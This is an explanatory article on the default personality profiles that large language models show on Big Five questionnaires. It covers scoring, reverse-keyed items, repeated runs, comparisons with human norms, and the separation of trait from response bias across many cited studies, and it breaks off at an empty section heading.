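# Default personality profiles in large language models and how they show under role-play

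## What a default personality profile is

A default personality profile is the set of average scores a large language model gets when it takes a personality questionnaire many times without being told to play a character. The usual profile shows low neuroticism (little reported worry, low mood, irritability or stress), high agreeableness and high conscientiousness. For example, when asked to rate how accurately "I worry about things" describes it, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), a chatbot with this profile will mostly answer 1 or 2, however many times the tester clears the conversation and asks again.

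*Vibe Check* (2025), mainly a study of how people respond to chatbots with different personalities, includes a small test of this kind. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each answered a 20-statement questionnaire 30 times with no assigned personality. Their average scores for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, ranged from 4.00 to 4.47 out of 5, equivalent to neuroticism scores of about 1.5 to 2.0. The standard deviation across runs never exceeded 0.23. GPT-4o scored 5.00 on agreeableness every time.

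The pattern has exceptions. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova et al., 2026), nearly all of the 22 recent models tested scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older test, given in Russian.

### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most personality research describes people on five broad traits, known as the Big Five. *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) describes openness as intellectual curiosity and a taste for the arts, conscientiousness as goal-directed and controlled behaviour, and agreeableness as cooperation and helpfulness. It links extraversion to positive feeling and neuroticism to negative feeling. Each trait is a scale rather than a type, so everyone has a score on all five. For neuroticism, *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) lists words like anxious,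 moody and insecure at the high end, and calm, resilient and steady at the low end.

Much of the work on language models uses one of two families of questionnaire. The first consists of the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44 short statements, and its revision, the BFI-2, which has 60, twelve for each trait. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. The second family draws on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of statements that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg presented in 1996. The best-known IPIP questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements and splits each trait into six narrower facets. For neuroticism, these are anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation and vulnerability.

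The 300-statement form takes a long time to answer, and Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, cut it to 120 statements, four per facet. Johnson repeatedly removed the statement that fitted worst with the rest of its facet, then read through the remaining statements to look for near-duplicates. The first statement in both versions is "Worry about things".

For people, scores on these forms have some support from outside the questionnaire. In one of Johnson's samples, acquaintances rated 160 people who had filled in the long form. The neuroticism score from the shorter set of statements correlated with the acquaintances' ratings at 0.49, which is respectable for a comparison of self-ratings with ratings by others. We can't assume that the same support carries over to a language model. The standard IPIP instructions tell respondents to compare themselves with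 people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A model has no such acquaintances. It also has no room, but it still responds to "Leave a mess in my room", one of the 24 conscientiousness statements in Johnson's form.

### Scoring four statements by hand

Personality questionnaires mix forward-keyed statements, where agreement raises the trait score, with reverse-keyed statements, where agreement lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I am relaxed most of the time" is reverse-keyed. Under the IPIP's scoring rule, answers to a forward-keyed statement earn from 1 point for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate". The points are reversed for a reverse-keyed statement, which can be done quickly by subtracting the answer from 6.

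Here are four IPIP statements, taken from the list in *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026), with the answers that a calm respondent might give:

| Statement | Keying for neuroticism | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | forward | 2 | 2 |
| I get stressed out easily | forward | 1 | 1 |
| I am relaxed most of the time | reverse | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| I seldom feel blue | reverse | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

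The points add up to 6, an average of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the reversal, the answers 2, 1, 5 and 4 would average 3.0, and a very calm respondent would appear to be in the middle of the scale. Some researchers score emotional stability instead, which reverses the direction of every item and turns 1.5 into 4.5.

Reverse-keyed statements also guard against response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content. In the example above, someone who answers 4 to everything gets 4, 4, 2 and 2 points, an average of 3.0, so the bias cancels out. With only the two forward-keyed statements, the same person would score 4.0 and appear anxious.

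Reverse-keyed statements guard against response bias only to the extent that they balance the forward-keyed ones. The 300-statement form is nearly balanced for neuroticism, with 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed statements, according to Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. In the 120-statement form, 17 of the 24 neuroticism statements are forward-keyed, but only 7 of the 24 agreeableness statements are. Johnson knowingly accepted this imbalance because balancing the statements would have reduced internal consistency, and because there was little convincing evidence that response bias matters much in people.

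The imbalance is harder to dismiss with language models. Under Johnson's key, a respondent who marked all 120 items "very inaccurate" without reading them would score 2.2 on neuroticism, 3.8 on agreeableness and 3.2 on conscientiousness, a weaker version of the usual default profile.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. The short neuroticism scale that the IPIP lists for its Mini-IPIP6, a close relative of the questionnaire in *Vibe Check*, has two statements scored forward and two scored in reverse. On a scale built that way, giving the same answer to every statement produces a score of 3.0, well above 1.5 or 2.0.

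### Base models, assistants and personas

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, so it will continue an anxious diary as readily as a cheerful one. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Meyer and colleagues point out that developers use this stage to deliberately cultivate a particular disposition.

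A system prompt is text that comes before the conversation, usually written by whoever deploys the model and hidden from the user. A persona is a description of a character or person for the model to play, often placed in the system prompt. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), the instruction is empty in the default condition, and in one of the persona conditions it begins "You are a person with very low Neuroticism."

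Other designs do not clearly separate the default from a persona. Bodroža and colleagues told their models to pretend to be human, which is a minimal persona. Even with an empty instruction, a model still answers as the assistant it was post-trained to be, so "no persona" means no persona beyond the one the developers built in.

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of each next piece of text is. Suppose a model gives the answer "1" a probability of 0.2, "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.1. At temperature 1, the software draws answers in those proportions, so they vary between runs and average 1.9 over many runs. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely answer, so every run gives "2". If a tester reports almost no variation between runs, the temperature setting may be the reason.

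Studies differ on how much temperature affects scores in practice. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models the BFI-2 at several temperatures and found that neuroticism and extraversion shifted. Fedorinina and colleagues used the same questionnaire and found that scores were very stable between temperatures 0 and 1.

### Three meanings of "baseline"

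The claim that a model has a personality baseline may mean only that its average score is reproducible. It may also mean that this average differs from a human norm, or that the model's usual disposition persists when it plays someone else. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

Suppose that a model called Larch has taken the BFI-2 three hundred times with no persona. Its extraversion score averages 3.2 and hardly varies. The score is reproducible, but it doesn't distinguish Larch from the average person, because the human average that Bodroža and colleagues use for comparison is 3.23.

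Larch also averages a steady 1.6 on neuroticism, well below the human average of 3.07 (standard deviation 0.87). When the tester tells Larch to answer as a night clerk who checks the locks four times before sitting down, its score rises to 4.4, about what anyone reading the description would expect. Larch's low default has no visible effect on how it plays the role.

Larch's default agreeableness, by contrast, partly carries over into role-play. Larch averages 4.8 with no persona and scores 3.9 when playing a landlord who enjoys evicting people, though readers of the description would rate the landlord near 2.

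Showing that a default profile is reproducible requires repeated runs, preferably with varied wording, statement order and temperature. This is an easier test for a model than for a person. The IPIP gives a one-year correlation of 0.69 for its four-statement neuroticism scale, which means that people who scored high one year tended to score high the next, even though much may have happened to them in between. A model run thirty times in an afternoon doesn't change between runs.

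To say that a model's personality differs from people's, researchers need a human norm and a rule for how large a difference must be to count. Bodroža and colleagues counted only scores more than one standard deviation from the human average, so a neuroticism score from 2.20 to 3.94 did not count as different. Their seven models averaged between 2.33 and 3.04, all below the human average but within that range. With a narrower range, some of the same scores would have counted as different.

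Persistence is the hardest of the three to test, because the tester needs an independent estimate of how the character should score. Without one, a calm score during role-play may reflect the character rather than the model's default.

All three claims could be true of a system with no inner experience. The first is about the spread of a set of questionnaire scores, the second about the gap between two averages, and the third about how far scores move when the prompt changes. Fedorinina and colleagues explicitly use "personality" to mean patterns of questionnaire responses, without suggesting that a model has psychological traits in the human sense.

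### The baseline as a bias that detail can compress

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, offer a hypothesis that connects the second meaning to the third. They want to use language models as stand-ins for human populations in social research, and they set aside whether a model has a personality of its own. They treat the baseline, which they measured in 300 runs without a persona, as an unwanted systematic bias, with low neuroticism as the main example. They suggest that this bias comes from both the mix of text used in pretraining (the stage that produces the base model) and the alignment training that follows.

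Under the proposed mechanism, when a persona contains only an age and a sex, the model fills in the rest with its usual tendencies. Each realistic detail that bears on a trait leaves less to fill in, so the bias becomes "compressed". For example, if a 23-year-old woman is described only briefly, how anxious she seems depends almost entirely on the model's defaults. Including her debts and sleepless nights reduces that dependence. The hypothesis also implies that if the model writes the personas too, the bias enters twice, first when the model invents an unusually calm character and again when it answers as that character.

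Bai and colleagues describe part of this using conditional probability. If θ is a set of trait scores and d is the persona description, the model's answers in the role come from a distribution P(θ | d), which narrows as d becomes more detailed. But the distribution can narrow without its centre moving. A detailed persona could make the answers more consistent from run to run and leave them just as unnaturally calm as before. The bias is compressed only if the centre moves away from the default and towards the score that suits the character, so greater stability alone is not evidence of compression. Their role-play experiments include such movement as well.

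There is less evidence for the claim about where the profile comes from. Bai and colleagues tested only one model, a DeepSeek chat model that had already been through post-training. Separating the effects of the pretraining text from those of alignment requires comparing a base model with the assistant that developers made from it, which repeated runs on the finished assistant cannot replace.

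## Questionnaires given without a persona

Testers usually measure a default profile by giving the finished assistant the same questionnaire repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and averaging the scores. Their methods vary considerably, and some of the differences affect the scores.

### The procedure step by step

The tester first writes an instruction that explains the rating scale and answer format without describing a character. Some instructions are more neutral than others. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a fairly detailed instruction, with a rule for how an AI should apply the statements to itself and a request to answer from stable tendencies. Fedorinina and colleagues chose the wording that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. In translation,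 it begins "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire."

The tester then presents the statements, either one at a time or in blocks. Shao and colleagues sent each statement as a separate request, so a model could not adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. Blocks need fewer requests and are closer to what a person sees, but they can change the result. In a study reported by the psychology news site PsyPost, models given larger batches of questions tended to score lower on neuroticism and higher on the other four traits.

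In their 300-run test of DeepSeek-V3, Bai and colleagues split the 120 statements of Johnson's form into six blocks of 20 because the model returned only about 50 answers when they sent all the statements at once. The model also occasionally picked answers at random, so they required it to justify every choice, which they say significantly improved its responses. This requirement may also affect which answers the model gives, because it has to pick a number it can justify.

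Some replies contain no usable number, so the tester needs a rule for them. One option is to repeat the question until the model gives a valid answer. Shao and colleagues stopped after five attempts and recorded the statement as unanswered.

The tester repeats the whole questionnaire in new conversations, scores each run separately, and reports the mean and standard deviation for each trait. Bai and colleagues did this at a temperature of 0.7. They describe the baseline as fairly stable on most traits and low in neuroticism, but published the scores only as a chart. When they tested personas the same way, they also removed outlying runs before measuring the spread, which makes any profile look more stable.

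### Three GPT models and a human norm

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for exact scores. It reports the default profiles of three OpenAI models, measured before they played cooperation games. Each model took the 44-statement BFI 20 times. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

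| Trait | People | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5's gap, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 (0.66) | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.69 (0.17) | +1.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 4.06 (0.12) | 4.12 (0.32) | 4.69 (0.16) | +1.56 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.78 (0.11) | 3.15 (0.28) | 3.10 (0.37) | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 (0.72) | 4.24 (0.13) | 4.27 (0.32) | 4.27 (0.18) | +0.85 |
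| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 1.96 (0.20) | 1.98 (0.39) | 2.11 (0.21) | −1.06 |

The last column is the difference between GPT-5 and the human mean, divided by the human standard deviation. For neuroticism, that is (2.11 − 3.04) ÷ 0.88 = −1.06. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in seven scores lower than GPT-5 on neuroticism, and about one in seventeen scores higher on conscientiousness. Such scores would not be very unusual in one person, but three successive generations of model all differ from people in the same direction on four of the five traits, which is more notable.

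By the one-standard-deviation rule that Bodroža and colleagues used, all three models differ from people on neuroticism. GPT-3.5-turbo scores 1.23 standard deviations below the human mean, GPT-4o 1.20 and GPT-5 1.06. None differs on agreeableness, with gaps of 0.81 to 0.85, even though high agreeableness is part of the usual profile. Only GPT-5 differs on conscientiousness; the two older models are 0.70 and 0.78 standard deviations above the human mean.

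Sakai and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 scores higher on conscientiousness than its predecessors because it makes fewer things up and reasons more consistently. This is a guess, since comparing three models from one company cannot test it, and a model could become more accurate without rating itself as more thorough.

They also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 for the older models and four levels of reasoning effort for GPT-5. The spread of the scores changed, but the means hardly moved. By contrast, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found that neuroticism fell as the temperature rose towards 2 (a correlation of −0.59). This is odd, because more random answers should pull a low score up towards the middle of the scale. They gave the questionnaire only once at each temperature and note that answers became unstable above about 0.5, so this result is weak evidence about the settings that most testers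 use.

### Why 300 runs are not 300 respondents

The models' standard deviations in the table range from 0.11 to 0.39 and measure how much one model's scores vary when it retakes the test. Those for people range from 0.66 to 0.90 and measure how much people differ from one another. Sakai and colleagues take the difference as a sign that each model has a stable profile, but a fairer comparison would be with one person who took the BFI 20 times.

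For the same reason, 300 runs of one model are not equivalent to 300 respondents. Extra runs reduce sampling noise, the chance variation in an average over a limited number of runs. Its usual measure is the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of runs. For GPT-5's neuroticism score, the standard error is 0.21/√20, or about 0.05, with 20 runs and would be about 0.01 with 300.

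Those 300 runs would give a very precise average for one set of statements with one instruction. They would say nothing about other wordings. Suppose that rewording the questionnaire typically shifts a model's average by 0.3 points. If a tester uses W wordings and R runs of each, the typical error is

√(0.3²/W + 0.21²/(W × R)).

With one wording, this is 0.30 after 300 runs, almost the same as after 20. When the 300 runs are split evenly across ten wordings, it falls to about 0.10.

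A model's score for a trait can depend heavily on the questionnaire. GPT-4o averaged 4.27 for agreeableness on the BFI but 5.00 on the 20-statement questionnaire in *Vibe Check*. Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave five questionnaires to five GPT and Llama models in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, with 100 runs at or near temperature 0. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 for neuroticism on the BFI, which is above the human mean, but 2.4 on the 20-statement Mini-IPIP. Llama 3.1 scored 3.4 for neuroticism on the BFI and 1.6 on the Mini-IPIP.

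Part of that gap may come from how Bhandari and colleagues prepared the statements. They worried that the models had seen the originals in training, so they had GPT-4o reword them and used software to check that each new version was similar enough to the original. This check can miss a paraphrase that reverses the meaning, because such software often rates sentences about being calm and being tense as similar. Reversed statements would pull a low neuroticism score towards the middle of the scale.

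Claims about language models in general require data from many models, not just many runs. Shao and colleagues therefore averaged each model's runs before comparing Chinese companies' models with those of international companies. This left three models in one group and six in the other. Nine models can be split this way in only 84 ways, so even the largest possible difference would arise by chance about one time in 84. Shao and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

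### Profiles of models from 2025 and 2026

The study by Shao and colleagues is the most thorough recent test of default profiles. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in English and five times in Chinese, for a total of 14,130 requests before retries. One questionnaire was a 50-statement IPIP measure of the Big Five, on which most models scored fairly high in openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness.

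Shao and colleagues then compared the models' scores with those of 603,322 people who had answered the same 50 statements online. The models were closest to people on extraversion and furthest from them on conscientiousness and emotional stability. This is close to the pattern for GPT-5 in the table above, although the questionnaire and the models were different.

Smaller tests have found similar results. Shirakashi (2025) gave the BFI to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and found a more extreme version of the profile, with scores of 4.79 for conscientiousness, 4.53 for agreeableness and 1.25 for neuroticism. The 3,520 assessments mentioned in the abstract may be individual answers rather than completed questionnaires, since eight models rating 44 statements ten times each would give exactly that number.

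AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026) covers 12 models but has only 20 scored runs without a persona. Converted to a five-point scale, the scores from those runs average 4.49 for conscientiousness, 4.35 for agreeableness and 1.85 for neuroticism. Six of the 20 runs used models from the Nemotron family, which scored closer to the middle of the scale, so the averages probably understate how pronounced the profile is in most of the other models.

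### Differences between model families

Two models from the same company may have very similar or quite different profiles. In the study by Shao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more alike than any other pair. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were also fairly close. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were much further apart, with clear differences in conscientiousness and emotional stability. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 stood out mainly on a questionnaire about social hierarchy, where its answers showed the most support for some groups dominating others.

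AI Psychometrics Lab also found that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.99 out of 5 for conscientiousness. Grok 4.1 Fast was unusually extraverted at 4.10 and scored 1.03 for neuroticism, which means it gave nearly every neuroticism statement the calmest possible answer. Its scores varied very little between runs, partly because a score so close to the minimum can hardly go lower. Mistral-small-creative was the clearest exception to the usual profile, with the highest neuroticism and the lowest agreeableness of the group, but the lab ran it only once.

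The personal blog Zonted provides weaker evidence about newer models. It describes 100 runs per model of a 50-statement IPIP questionnaire. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly identical profiles, and Grok 4.3 had a different one.

Answers to individual statements can distinguish models with similar profiles. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier on four of their five rounds of testing and had it guess which model had produced each set of answers in the remaining round. Using all seven questionnaires, it was right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. When it was trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other, its accuracy fell to 78% or 73%, depending on the training language.

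### Unanswered statements and the effect of language

In the same study, 13% of the statements had no valid answer after five attempts. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 27% for statements about emotional stability, but under 4% for those about dominating other groups or enjoying cruelty. Some of the missing answers were refusals or replies that the statement did not apply to an AI, while others were empty or in the wrong format.

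Shao and colleagues calculated each trait score from only the statements a model answered, so an emotional stability score rests on about seven statements out of ten on average. Suppose a model answers seven statements with an average of 4.6 and skips three that it would have rated at 3. Its reported score is 4.6, but the full set would have given about 4.1. The retries also hide some refusals, because a model that refused four times and then gave a number counts as having answered.

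Every model left more statements unanswered in English than in Chinese. In Chinese, the models tended to score lower on emotional stability and agreeableness and higher on extraversion, though the size of the shift varied by model. A default profile measured in English may therefore differ from the one a Chinese-speaking user would see.

### Older results and exceptions

Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in nearly all of their 22 models. One possible reason is that the test was in Russian, but it also differed from most others in three more ways. The prompt told the model that it was human, the whole questionnaire was sent in a single message, and the Eysenck inventory allows only yes-or-no answers. Their design cannot show which of these differences mattered. Scores also varied between models. GPT-5.2 was among the lowest scorers on neuroticism, while Gemma 3 and the Russian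 model GigaChat scored highest.

The usual profile also appeared in some models that were not chatbots. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) studied BERT-type models, which developers mainly use to classify text. They gave each model BFI statements with their possible answers and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. This method involves no random choice, so it needs no repeated runs. The six models they tested in English had very similar profiles, with low neuroticism, high agreeableness and, unlike most recent chatbots, high extraversion. The three they tested in German differed more from one another, and one scored high only on conscientiousness.

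In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to pretend that it was not an AI, because OpenAI's models kept pointing out that they were. Speed typed in the questions by hand on several days between June and July 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 3.25 for neuroticism on the BFI every time, slightly above the human mean. Sakai and colleagues later measured a lower score, 1.96, for GPT-3.5-turbo.

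Speed's figure of 3.25 is hard to interpret as a disposition. GPT-3.5 got the same score when it adopted a deliberately negative persona, as did GPT-4 and an early version of Grok, even though the answers to individual statements varied. A scoring mistake, such as forgetting to reverse the scores for reverse-keyed statements, could produce this pattern, but Speed does not identify the cause.

### Four-letter types

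Some testers also sort models into four-letter types, in the style of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. The letters stand for extraversion or introversion (E or I), sensing or intuition (S or N), thinking or feeling (T or F), and judging or perceiving (J or P). "Judging" here means a preference for order and settled plans. The type a model gets depends heavily on the test.

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 21 prompts instead of a questionnaire. The prompts included physics puzzles and questions with false premises, and Claude Opus 4.1 assigned each model a personality type based on its replies. It classified eleven models as ISTJ and five as ESTJ. Pei and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards clear, logical and decisive answers, which match the letters S, T and J. But physics puzzles call for that kind of answer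 from anyone. Claude Opus 4.1 was also one of the 18 models, so it judged its own replies.

AI Psychometrics Lab gave models a questionnaire designed to measure personality types, and 10 of 15 results were INTJ. When the lab worked out types from Big Five scores instead, all five results were ENFJ.

The lab's average Big Five profile shows how this can happen. On a five-point scale, the scores are 3.40 for extraversion, 3.62 for openness, 4.35 for agreeableness and 4.49 for conscientiousness. If a tester matches openness to intuition, agreeableness to feeling and conscientiousness to judging, and splits each scale at its midpoint of 3, the result is ENFJ because all four scores are above 3. This method classes a very agreeable model as feeling, however logical its answers are.

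The first letter is especially unreliable. GPT-5, with an extraversion score of 3.10, counts as an extravert if the dividing line is the midpoint of the scale, but as an introvert if it is the human mean of 3.18. Shao and colleagues also used a type questionnaire, and its extraversion statements went unanswered 36% of the time, more than those for any other trait they measured. The J is more consistent, appearing in ISTJ, ESTJ, INTJ and ENFJ, and it fits the high conscientiousness scores that most of these models get on Big Five questionnaires.

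## Whether the scores measure a trait or a habit of answering

Most recent chatbots rate themselves as calm, agreeable and conscientious, and do so again when testers repeat the questionnaire. A model may be responding to what each statement means, or it may favour one end of the scale whatever the statement is about. Either could produce the same steady score if the questionnaire has more statements keyed one way than the other.

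### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two common kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is how stable scores are over time. Internal consistency is how closely the answers to a scale's statements are related. On an internally consistent scale, respondents who agree with "I worry about things" also tend to agree with "I get stressed out easily".

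The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Here k is the number of statements and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them, after reversing the scores of reverse-keyed statements. Researchers conventionally call an alpha of 0.9 or more excellent, but that is easy to reach on a long scale. The 300-statement IPIP-NEO has 60 statements per trait, so an average correlation of only 0.35 gives an alpha of 0.97.

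Reliable scores are not necessarily valid. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The resulting scales were internally consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93, but the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendency also produced unrelated rankings of the models.

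### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues offer a way to tell a trait from a habit of answering. They treat each answer x as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

In this equation, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), and k is the keying, which is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ is the trait level, b is the response bias, and ε is random noise.

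The trait moves answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while a bias moves both in the same direction. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed statements and R is the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any reversal of scores, then F should be about θ + b and R about 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between them gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

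trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 3.8 on both the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed neuroticism statements. Its estimated trait level is 3 + 0/2 = 3.0, the midpoint of the scale, and its bias is 3.8 − 3 = +0.8. A tester who used only the forward-keyed statements would score the model at 3.8 and call it neurotic, while one who used only the reverse-keyed statements would score it at 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and call it calm.

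Most questionnaires fall between these extremes. With f forward-keyed and r reverse-keyed statements, the expected score is θ + b(f − r)/(f + r). The table shows what this model would score on several neuroticism scales.

| Neuroticism scale | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed statements only | all | none | 3.80 |
| 120-statement IPIP form | 17 | 7 | 3.33 |
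| 44-statement BFI | 5 | 3 | 3.20 |
| 300-statement IPIP-NEO | 33 | 27 | 3.08 |
| Mini-IPIP6 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Reverse-keyed statements only | none | all | 2.20 |

The Eysenck inventory belongs in the top row because "yes" is the neurotic answer to all its neuroticism questions. This may help explain the high neuroticism scores that Fedorinina and colleagues found. A model that tends to say yes would score high on that test even if it scored low on a balanced scale.

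### The evidence from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied this method to 56 post-trained models. Of these, 46 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The other ten were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. Each model answered the 300-statement IPIP-NEO at temperature 0, with every statement in a new conversation. For comparison, the researchers used the answers of 20,993 people from Johnson's archive.

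People with a higher F tend to have a lower R, as expected if people differ mainly in the trait. For neuroticism, the correlation between F and R is −0.82 in people but +0.68 in models, so a model that agrees more than others with "I worry about things" also tends to agree more with "I keep my cool". For the other four traits, the correlations range from −0.69 to −0.75 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

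For a correlation ρ, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, this share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across all five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 statements. Excluding them lowered the correlations slightly, to between +0.55 and +0.74. Meyer and colleagues also checked whether the models were just misreading negatives such as "not". Leaving out the reverse-keyed statements that contained a negation hardly changed the results.

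These percentages describe the raw answers, and a well-balanced scale removes most of the bias from the final score. By the same equations, a bias share of 84% in the raw answers would mean that bias accounts for about 5% of the variation in neuroticism scores on the 300-statement form, 25% on the BFI and nearly half on the 120-statement IPIP form. A ranking of models on the 120-statement form could therefore reflect their answering habits as much as their neuroticism.

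Balancing the statements cancels out the bias but leaves little consistent variation for comparing models. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, 24 of which measure attitudes to risk. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced ones, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one task. The proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated much more strongly with internal consistency in models (−0.95) than in people (−0.41). The pattern held across ten ways of presenting the questions and reading the answers.

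### Larger and proprietary models

Larger models are not much less biased. Among the 46 open-weight models, the size of the bias had a correlation of −0.14 to −0.25 with the logarithm of the parameter count, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with 46 models a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so larger models may still be modestly less biased.

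The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones on every trait, although the difference was significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that even these models are outside the human range, based partly on a comparison with the average human respondent. Averaging thousands of people removes the noise in each person's answers, but it also cancels out those who lean towards "accurate" against those who lean the other way, so the average person looks less biased than most real people. The comparison with the median person is more informative, and it shows no difference on two of the five traits.

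The cause of the bias is unclear. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Each model leans in a consistent direction, and by a similar amount, across the scales of one questionnaire, so the bias is not just noise. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is an obvious candidate, but it should push every model towards agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people.

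### A low score that all models share

The study explains why models differ from one another, but not why they might all be calm. Five models could have the same neuroticism trait level, 1.8, but biases of −0.6, −0.3, 0, +0.3 and +0.6. Their forward-keyed averages would run from 1.2 to 2.4 and their reverse-keyed averages from 3.6 to 4.8. The correlation between the two averages would be +1, so bias would account for 100% of the variation between the models. Yet all five would score 1.8 on a balanced scale, well below the human average of about 3.

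A trait level that every model shares adds nothing to the variation between models, so a bias share of 81% to 90% cannot refute a shared baseline. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to a much larger sample of 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The questionnaire is therefore a poor tool for telling models apart, but we would expect the same result if most models had roughly the same profile.

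The same study found that four of the Big Five traits merged into a single dimension in the models, with correlations of at least 0.92, whereas the five are only weakly related to one another in people. A model's scores may therefore be closer to one overall rating than to five independent ones.

Meyer and colleagues challenge the usual profile more directly. They report that the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint for all five traits. A model at the midpoint would not be unusually calm, because the human average for neuroticism is also close to the midpoint. It would be less agreeable than most people, since people average 3.66 for agreeableness on the BFI.

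That description may not fit the chatbots that most people use. Four-fifths of the sample consists of open-weight models, and half of those have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. The five models that gave the same answer to every statement have an estimated trait level of exactly 3.0, and any model that only partly understands the statements will score close to that. The main text gives no neuroticism estimates for individual models, but BFI scores from other studies are enough to work out a range.

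The BFI has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed neuroticism statements. A model that answered "1" to all eight would score (5 × 1 + 3 × 5)/8 = 2.5, the lowest score that a respondent with a trait level of 3.0 can get from bias alone. Sakai and colleagues measured 2.11 for GPT-5 and 1.98 for GPT-4o. Both are below 2.5, so these models must have distinguished to some extent between statements about being anxious and statements about being calm.

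The range follows from the answer scale, on which no average can be below 1 or above 5. For GPT-5's score, one extreme is an average of 1 on the forward-keyed statements and 2.04 on the reverse-keyed ones, which gives a trait level of 2.5. At the other extreme, the averages are 2.78 and 5, which gives 1.9. Even at 2.5, GPT-5 would be below the human mean of 3.04.

Bias can distort more extreme scores even less. The eight models Shirakashi tested averaged 1.25, which implies an average trait level between 1.2 and 1.3.

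So for several leading proprietary models, low neuroticism is not an artefact of keying, but it could still be an artefact of something else, such as a learned preference for descriptions that sound good. The equation can't separate that preference from the trait, because θ includes anything that makes a model answer according to the content of a statement.

### Changes in order, wording and reasoning

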